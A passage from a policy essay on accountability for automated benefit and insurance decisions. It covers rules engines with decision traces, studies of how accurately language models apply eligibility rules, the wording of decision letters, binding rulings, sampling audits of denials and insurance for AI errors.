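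Override rates would be better evidence, but insurers do not routinely publish how often their doctors reject a recommended denial. Even a published rate would be ambiguous, because a doctor who overrides 2% of recommendations may be accepting bad ones without scrutiny or correctly agreeing with good ones. An insurer could tell the difference by mixing old cases that a panel has found to be wrongful denials into its doctors' caseload and counting how many they catch. Mello and colleagues also propose that insurers attest that doctors assess complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny, even if this saves less time.

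The argument for reviewing only denials is weaker outside medical coverage. Wrongly approving a loan can harm the borrower as well as the lender, because she may end up with a default on her record. A benefit agency that approves someone by mistake may later demand the money back, as the Dutch tax authority did. If the agency wrote off overpayments that were its own fault, the claimant would lose much less from a wrongful approval, and the argument would be stronger.

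A sign-off rule also gives an organisation a reason to avoid issuing a denial. If only a doctor can refuse Joan's rehabilitation but software can ask for more records, the insurer can keep asking until she goes home without it. The rule therefore also needs to limit repeated requests or require a person to review the case after the second request.

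## How to design an answer that someone stands behind

An organisation can honour or correct an answer only if it can find out how its system reached that answer. Joan's state could make this possible by dividing the work between a language model and a rules engine. The model reads her letters and forms and fills in a list of facts, such as her savings and monthly income. The engine applies the written rules to that list and saves a record of each rule it applied and the facts it used. This record, called a trace, supplies the grounds for the answer.

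### Deriving the answer from written rules

Eligibility rules often contain exceptions to exceptions. Suppose the state limits assets to $2,000. A share in land counts towards the limit, unless a co-owner refuses to sell, unless that co-owner is the applicant's spouse. Joan has $1,500 in savings and a share worth $6,000 in a plot she owns with her brother, who refuses to sell. A rules engine treats the asset test as one logical expression:

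passes = (savings + land ≤ 2,000) or (savings ≤ 2,000 and co-owner refuses and co-owner is not her spouse)

Joan's assets come to $7,500, so she fails the first part. She passes because she meets all three conditions in the second part, and the trace shows that her brother's refusal was the deciding factor.

A language model that makes the whole decision alone can misapply exceptions to a rule. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong* with 225 scenarios about UK citizenship requirements, construction insurance and an invented law on spacecraft crews. Under the invented law, a pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. All seven mistakes were wrongful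 refusals, such as rejecting a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence.

The researchers ran those seven scenarios ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. An agency that measured confidence by repeating the question would have seen perfect agreement. Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful refusals to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

In April, the researchers repeated the test with the same prompt and the same model name, and Opus 4.6 got 67 right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 56 to 58 out of 58 on the insurance scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60 on the spacecraft ones. Nobody had announced a new version of these models. Chance could explain a change of two answers, but it is a poor explanation for the Opus result. The test software may have been at fault, since an earlier fault caused a previous version of the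 paper to report 27% for another model that had scored 64%. If the models did change, an agency that measured a model's accuracy in March was using a different system by April without knowing it.

The rules engine gave the expected answer in all 225 scenarios, but the researchers measured accuracy against the same encoded rules that the engine runs, so perfect agreement was built in. If they had misread the law, the engine and the answer key would both have been wrong. All three researchers are also affiliated with Aethis, which develops the engine. By April, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models also had perfect scores on the insurance scenarios. On 20 harder ones, GPT-5.4 matched the engine's perfect score when set to reason briefly before answering, and the other models got 18 or 19. Newer models may do better, so the case for an engine rests more on its stability and its trace than on accuracy.

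A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions that other researchers wrote. A language model extracted the facts and the engine applied the rules. Together they got 900 cases right, or 94.8%. On their own, Claude Opus 4.7 got 879, Sonnet 4.6 got 871 and GPT-5.4 got 595. GPT-5.4 scored low largely because the prompt contained worked examples. Without them, its score on one task rose from 83 to 143 out of 154.

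The engine's advantage over the Claude models was clearest on three tasks the researchers had picked because they suited it. On six tasks picked at random, with 850 cases, it beat Opus 4.7 by 13 cases and Sonnet 4.6 by eight, and both leads could be due to chance.

Similar software can check the reasons an agency gives. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried this on CalFresh, California's version of SNAP food assistance. A language model translated the state's rules and the agency's stated reason into logic. A solver, software that checks whether a set of statements can all be true, then tested whether the reason could justify the decision. In one case, the agency had ended a single person's benefits because her income was too high. Her recorded income was $2,678.41 a month and the limit was $2,082, so the reason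 fitted the rule.

The researchers took 50 cases from appeal records and tested each one both as it was and with the outcome reversed. The solver classified every case correctly on income, residency, citizenship and resources, and 90% of cases correctly on student status. But reversing the outcome creates contradictions that are easy to catch and that agencies rarely make, such as approving people because they earn too much. Nearly all the original reasons passed, so the experiment doesn't show how often real notices misstate the law. It also didn't test whether the decisions were right.

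The solver was less accurate at identifying which rule a faulty explanation broke. On income cases, it scored 0.51 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and irrelevant rules. A system that always named the right rule and two irrelevant ones would score 0.50. Before posting letters, an agency could still use such a check to catch those that list several reasons when only some apply.

### What an engine leaves uncertain

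A rules engine can produce a wrong result if the facts it receives are wrong. If a language model reads each fact correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will read every fact correctly in about 87% of cases with 14 facts (0.99¹⁴). Some errors will not affect the result, but a misread asset figure easily could.

Unannounced model changes can also be a problem at this stage. On 94 questions about hearsay evidence, Simpson and colleagues' system got 90.4% right when Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and 86.2% when Opus 4.7 did. The difference is only four cases, but it shows that changing the model can change the results even when the rules stay the same. The practical remedy is to show claimants the extracted facts and let them correct mistakes.

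*PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant already used by five to ten staff at a New Jersey organisation that helps people with mental health and substance use problems. GPT-4 extracts details such as a person's age, income and savings. The developers translated eligibility rules from government websites into formulas by hand, and these formulas assess which benefits the person is likely to get. The main evaluation measured whether staff found the assistant useful and whether the services it suggested were real, so it is better evidence that the design is practical than that the eligibility assessments are right.

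The people who encode a rule can also misread it. The state systems that checked Medicaid renewals by household consistently applied the wrong rule, and a trace would have accurately recorded each wrong result. Simpson and colleagues have subject experts write test cases that every new version of the rules must pass. These tests catch mistakes only in situations the experts thought of, so an agency should add a test whenever an appeal exposes a mistake.

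Some rules cannot become plain logic because they contain terms that require judgement, such as "medically necessary", "good cause" and "undue hardship". An engine can refer such a term to a named official, who decides it and gives reasons, and then apply the remaining rules to that decision. If a model decides by itself that there was no good cause, the result will look like a mechanical application of the law even though the decisive step was a guess.

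### Writing the answer

Suppose the state has Joan's documents, and the engine finds that she qualifies. With invented rules and figures, her answer could read as follows.

> Yes, you qualify for 20 hours a week of help at home from 1 June. Your income is $1,100 a month (the limit is $1,800) and your savings are $1,500 (the limit is $2,000). We did not count your share in the land on Mill Road, because your brother wrote on 14 May that he will not sell. The nurse who assessed you on 12 May found that you need help washing and dressing. We used sections 12 and 14 of the Home Care Rules as they stood on 20 May. The answer may change if your income or savings go over these limits, or if your brother agrees to sell. Please tell us within ten days if any of these happens. The number of hours is a judgement. When we reassessed a random sample of people last year, the number changed for 12 in every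 100. The Department of Home Care is responsible for this answer and will pay for hours worked under it until we tell you in writing that the answer has changed. We will not ask for the money back if you gave us correct information. To correct a fact or dispute the answer, contact the review desk with reference 4471. A caseworker who can change the answer will reply within five working days. You can also ask for a hearing before an independent judge by 20 August.

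A hedged version would be shorter.

> You may qualify for help at home, depending on your income, assets and care needs. Jointly owned property may affect your eligibility. Rules can change, so please check with an adviser before making any decisions.

Every sentence in the hedged version is true, and would be true for almost any applicant. It lists three conditions the Department has already checked in Joan's case. She can't correct it, because none of it is about her. If her brother has changed his mind since 14 May, the first letter gives her a reason to say so before she hires anyone.

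The first letter also includes uncertainty, but only about the number of hours, and it states how often that number changes. It gives no percentage for the asset test because the rule determines the result once the facts are right, and "93% confident" would leave Joan wondering which fact was in doubt. If the software had trouble reading her brother's letter, the Department should ask Joan to confirm what the letter says.

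A refusal needs the same parts. Before the brother's letter arrived, a good answer would have been: "No, because your savings and land come to $7,500 and the limit is $2,000. If your brother will not sell, send us a signed letter from him and we will not count the land."

The longer letter is untested and carries a risk, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident even in wrong answers. An agency could test it by inserting one wrong fact into some practice letters, both long and short, and comparing how many readers notice the error in each version.

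### Binding the agency

Joan gains little from this letter if the Department can later disown it. So the Department has to save her question, the facts, the answer, and the versions of the rules and the model, and give her a copy. According to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025), some federal agencies have improved their records of automated conversations since ACUS made its recommendations.

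Leigh Osofsky and Joshua Blank, whose research led to those recommendations, also wanted automated guidance to bind agencies, at least enough to protect people from penalties when they reasonably rely on a wrong answer. ACUS adopted 20 of their proposals but not this one.

Waiving repayment would go further, and US Social Security rules already do this for some overpayments. If someone accepts a payment because an official source within the agency misinformed her, the agency treats her as without fault and does not recover the money. The rule refers to a source, not an officer or employee, so the agency's chatbot could plausibly count.

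A waiver would not help with Joan's earlier $2,400 loss, because she paid the aide herself. To cover such a loss, the Department would have to promise to reimburse people who rely on its answers. That promise is still a proposal, and a US agency would often need new legislation to make it.

Tax and customs authorities have long given binding answers to individuals and companies. An importer can ask an EU customs authority how it will classify a product, and the ruling normally binds customs authorities throughout the EU for three years. The US tax authority generally honors a private letter ruling for the taxpayer who requested it, if she disclosed the relevant facts accurately. World Trade Organization rules require member countries to offer binding advance rulings on tariff classification.

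These rulings work because the applicant puts her facts in writing and the authority commits itself only on those facts. But most applicants are businesses with advisers, they may wait months, and a US tax ruling can cost tens of thousands of dollars. An engine could make a benefits ruling much cheaper to produce. Nobody has established whether an agency can safely issue binding answers within minutes to people who have no adviser and may not know which facts matter.

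Rules change, so an agency that once gave the right answer cannot promise the benefit forever, but it can promise notice. When an EU tariff ruling ends early, its holder can in some cases keep using it for up to six months for contracts she signed because of it. Joan's letter similarly covers hours worked until the Department writes to her. If the asset limit falls, the Department can run its saved cases through the new rules and write to everyone whose result changes. This is much harder with answers that a chatbot improvised.

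Agencies that are liable for wrong answers may hedge more or close the service. An agency can limit its liability by guaranteeing only answers based on complete documents and explicit rules. Suppose 60,000 of 100,000 questions qualify, 2% of those answers are wrong, and a wrong answer costs the claimant $500 on average. Compensation would total $600,000, or $10 per guaranteed answer, well below the $50 that a caseworker's time cost in earlier examples. Capping each payment would protect the agency from rare large losses, but would leave some people only partly compensated.

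The agency might still limit the guarantee to trivial questions. At present, however, agencies often have more reason to favor definite answers, whether or not they are right. UNC School of Law reports that agencies judge automated guidance mainly by user satisfaction and by how often the tool replies "I don't know". An agency should publish both the share of questions it answers with a guarantee and the share of those answers that prove wrong, because it can easily improve either figure by letting the other get worse.

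### Asking once and deciding on time

A rules engine can identify which missing facts matter by trying each possible value and checking whether the result changes. If Joan's land were worth $400, her assets would total $1,900 and she would pass whatever her brother wanted, so the state would not need his letter. If the land were worth $6,000, the result would depend on his letter. The state can then put every question that matters into one request, with a reason for each and a date for replying. Simpson and colleagues list question generation among their engine's functions but report no test of it.

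US credit law already requires something similar. A lender's notice of incompleteness must name the missing information and set a deadline. A benefit agency could also allow a second request only from a named caseworker, and only about something that came up in the first reply. The Department would lose some flexibility, but Joan would no longer have to replace an expired bank statement every month.

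A deadline also needs a consequence for the organisation that misses it. If Joan's Medicare Advantage insurer doesn't decide in time, federal rules treat her request as denied, and she can appeal. She doesn't have to keep waiting for a decision, but the insurer gets the result that costs it least. Laws in Kentucky and Michigan instead treat some prior authorization requests as approved if the insurer misses its deadline.

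Since 2014, France has treated two months of silence from an agency as acceptance of many administrative applications, but generally not of requests for money. The main objection to approving benefits by default is that an agency may never recover money it pays to someone who was not entitled to it. Fraudsters could also learn which applications take longest to process.

Provisional approval limits that risk. The US income support programme for disabled people can pay some applicants for up to six months before it decides whether they are disabled, and they generally keep the money if it decides they are not. Suppose Joan's state misses its deadline on 200 of 10,000 applications and pays for four weeks of care, worth $2,400, in each case. If 30 of those 200 people turn out not to qualify, the mistakes cost $72,000. The other 170 get four weeks of care they would otherwise have gone without.

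The deadline should start only after the agency has confirmed the applicant's identity and she has answered its one request. The agency also needs to be able to pause a suspicious case, provided a supervisor approves the written grounds. Auditors should check these pauses, or staff may start calling every difficult case suspicious.

Default approval can also cause hasty denials, because an official who is running out of time can avoid an automatic payment by refusing the claim. Requiring specific reasons makes this harder but does not prevent it. Existing schemes show that default and provisional approval can work administratively, but not how a benefit agency would behave if its software could issue thousands of refusals the day before a deadline.

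### Re-deciding denials that nobody appealed

The appeal figures for skilled nursing left the true share of wrong denials anywhere between 17% and 99%. A random sample of the unappealed ones would narrow that range considerably. Suppose independent reviewers re-decide 400 unappealed denials and find that 80, or 20%, were wrong. The standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.02

so the 95% range is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.02, or about 16% to 24%. Patients appealed 18% of the skilled nursing denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. If 20% of the other 82% were wrong, the overall error rate would be

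0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.335

or about 34%, with a range of roughly 30% to 37%. This counts every reversal as an error.

The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of denials, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. With 100 cases it would be about 8 percentage points, and with 1,600 about 2. It covers only chance differences in which cases are sampled, and does not include reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers recognise 90% of wrong denials but also mark 5% of correct ones as wrong, a measured rate of 20% corresponds to a true rate of about 18%. Having a second reviewer independently decide some of the cases helps to measure reviewer error.

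U.S. states have used sampling audits like this for denied unemployment insurance claims since August 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Each state samples 150 denials a year for each of three reasons: too little past earnings, the reason the job ended, and failure to meet continuing requirements such as looking for work. Investigators reconstruct the case and seek new evidence from the claimant, the employer and others. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states instructions for completing that year's samples.

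O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, reports that 9% to 19% of denials were improper over ten years. The brief comes from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, but it uses government figures. In 2023, 11% of denials for low earnings were improper nationally, compared with 26% in California and 35% in Georgia. The two state figures come from samples of about 140 cases each and have a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why they exceed the national rate.

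The audits also help locate the cause of errors. Errors in Georgia's earnings denials came almost entirely from incorrect wage records. In California, 97% of such denials contained an error, but most of the errors were procedural and did not change the result. An agency would cause needless alarm by publishing only the 97% figure, and would hide Georgia's problem by publishing only a national average.

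Figures for smaller groups can be even more informative. Nationally, in 7% of denials for low earnings, states had recalculated the claimant's wages without considering an alternative earnings period. Of these denials, 56% were improper, and they made up more than a third of all improper denials for low earnings. The 56% includes some mistakes that states had already found and corrected.

The method has weaknesses. In the 2024 figures, investigators completed 98% of their cases but did not interview the claimant in roughly half of them. They also examine only the original reason for the denial. If a state denied Joan's claim because it wrongly found that she had resigned, investigators would not discover that the state had also recorded her wages incorrectly.

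Health insurance has had at least one comparable audit. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the HHS inspector general took a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some. The inspector general found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points if the sample is treated as a simple random one.

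That figure is far below the overturn rates that insurers report for appealed denials, but it covers different services and an earlier year, and it predates much of the AI that insurers now use. Mello and colleagues report that many insurers do not document their models' accuracy, so an insurer may have no internal figure to compare with an audit.

Two recent proposals would make testing routine. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues for continuing, legally grounded evaluation of AI systems in use. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* suggests testing leading models on real policy and eligibility questions and publishing the results. Public tests would help an agency choose a model, but the agency would still need to review a sample of its own denials, because its documents and claimants differ from those in the test questions.

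When an audit finds wrongful denials, like those of the 80 people in the example, the organisation should also pay those people what it owes them and search its other denials for the same mistakes. The trace makes this search easier because the organisation can pull up every case that used the faulty rule.

### Charging vendors for mistakes

Many insurers and agencies buy their software or hire a contractor to make the decisions. Their contracts can require the vendor to pay when a denial proves wrong. As a partial precedent, Medicare's recovery auditors, contractors who earn a share of the improper payments they identify, must return their fee if an appeal overturns their finding. WISeR companies also lose their payment when a patient wins an appeal. Under both arrangements, however, contractors keep what they earn from wrong decisions that nobody challenges.

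A larger charge for each reversal does not solve this. Suppose a vendor owes $500 for every reversal, and 18% of wrongly denied patients appeal and win. Each wrong denial then costs the vendor $90 on average, while the patient loses $2,000. The charge would have to be about $11,100 per reversal ($2,000/0.18) for the vendor's expected cost to equal the patient's loss. A charge that large would also give the vendor a strong reason to make appeals difficult.

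An insurer can avoid both problems by basing the charge on the audit. Suppose it has 10,000 unappealed denials, and the audit sample gives an estimated error rate between 16% and 24%. At the low end, 1,600 denials were wrong, so a charge of $500 per wrong denial comes to $800,000, which the vendor owes even though no one appealed. Using the low end protects the vendor if the sample happens to contain unusually many errors. Medicare already does something similar with doctors and hospitals. Its contractors review a sample of bills, use it to estimate the total overpayment, and usually demand an amount near the low end of the range.

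The vendor should pay only for its own mistakes. It is responsible if the software misread Joan's savings, but the insurer is responsible if it supplied criteria stricter than Medicare's. The trace can often show which of these happened, but if a prediction model has no trace, the vendor and the insurer can blame each other. The audit must also include approvals, because a vendor that pays only for wrongful denials could protect itself by approving everything. Audit-based charges are still only a proposal for policing AI denials.

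### Insuring wrong answers

Vendors and private insurers may want to insure against these costs, but some companies that would sell them this insurance are withdrawing cover for AI. Carrier Management (2026) describes three optional generative AI exclusions from ISO, which writes standard policy forms. They apply to general liability policies and remove cover for various combinations of bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Even without these exclusions, such policies seldom cover purely financial loss, which is usually what a wrong answer about a benefit causes.

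The more important policy for an AI vendor is errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for this and two other types of policy. The exclusion reportedly removes cover for content or communications that a company creates with AI, which could include a chatbot's answer or an automated denial letter.

The number of policies with such exclusions is uncertain. In July, a coverage-dispute lawyer and a person who helped write the ISO forms told Claims Journal (republished in Carrier Management) that they did not know how widely insurers would adopt the exclusions. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the ISO exclusion is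 optional and that existing policies may still cover some AI losses. Many policies do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) reports a warning in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could lead to disputed claims. A company with such a policy is in much the same position as Joan with her hedged answer, because it may learn whether it is covered only after the loss.

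Insurers reasonably worry about repeated errors. Suppose 10,000 people each get an answer with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 100 people get a wrong answer in a typical year, and the number rarely exceeds 130. If all 10,000 answers depend on one rule that has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is still 100, but in a bad year all 10,000 are wrong. The insurer needs far larger reserves for the second case. It could cap the total payout, or require the vendor to test each rule change on a few cases before using it for everyone.

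Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. To price such cover, an insurer needs to know how often the system is wrong and how much each mistake costs, which random audits would help it estimate. The policy should also make the vendor pay the first part of each loss. Otherwise, insuring a known fault could be cheaper for the vendor than fixing it, and claimants would keep getting the same wrong answer.
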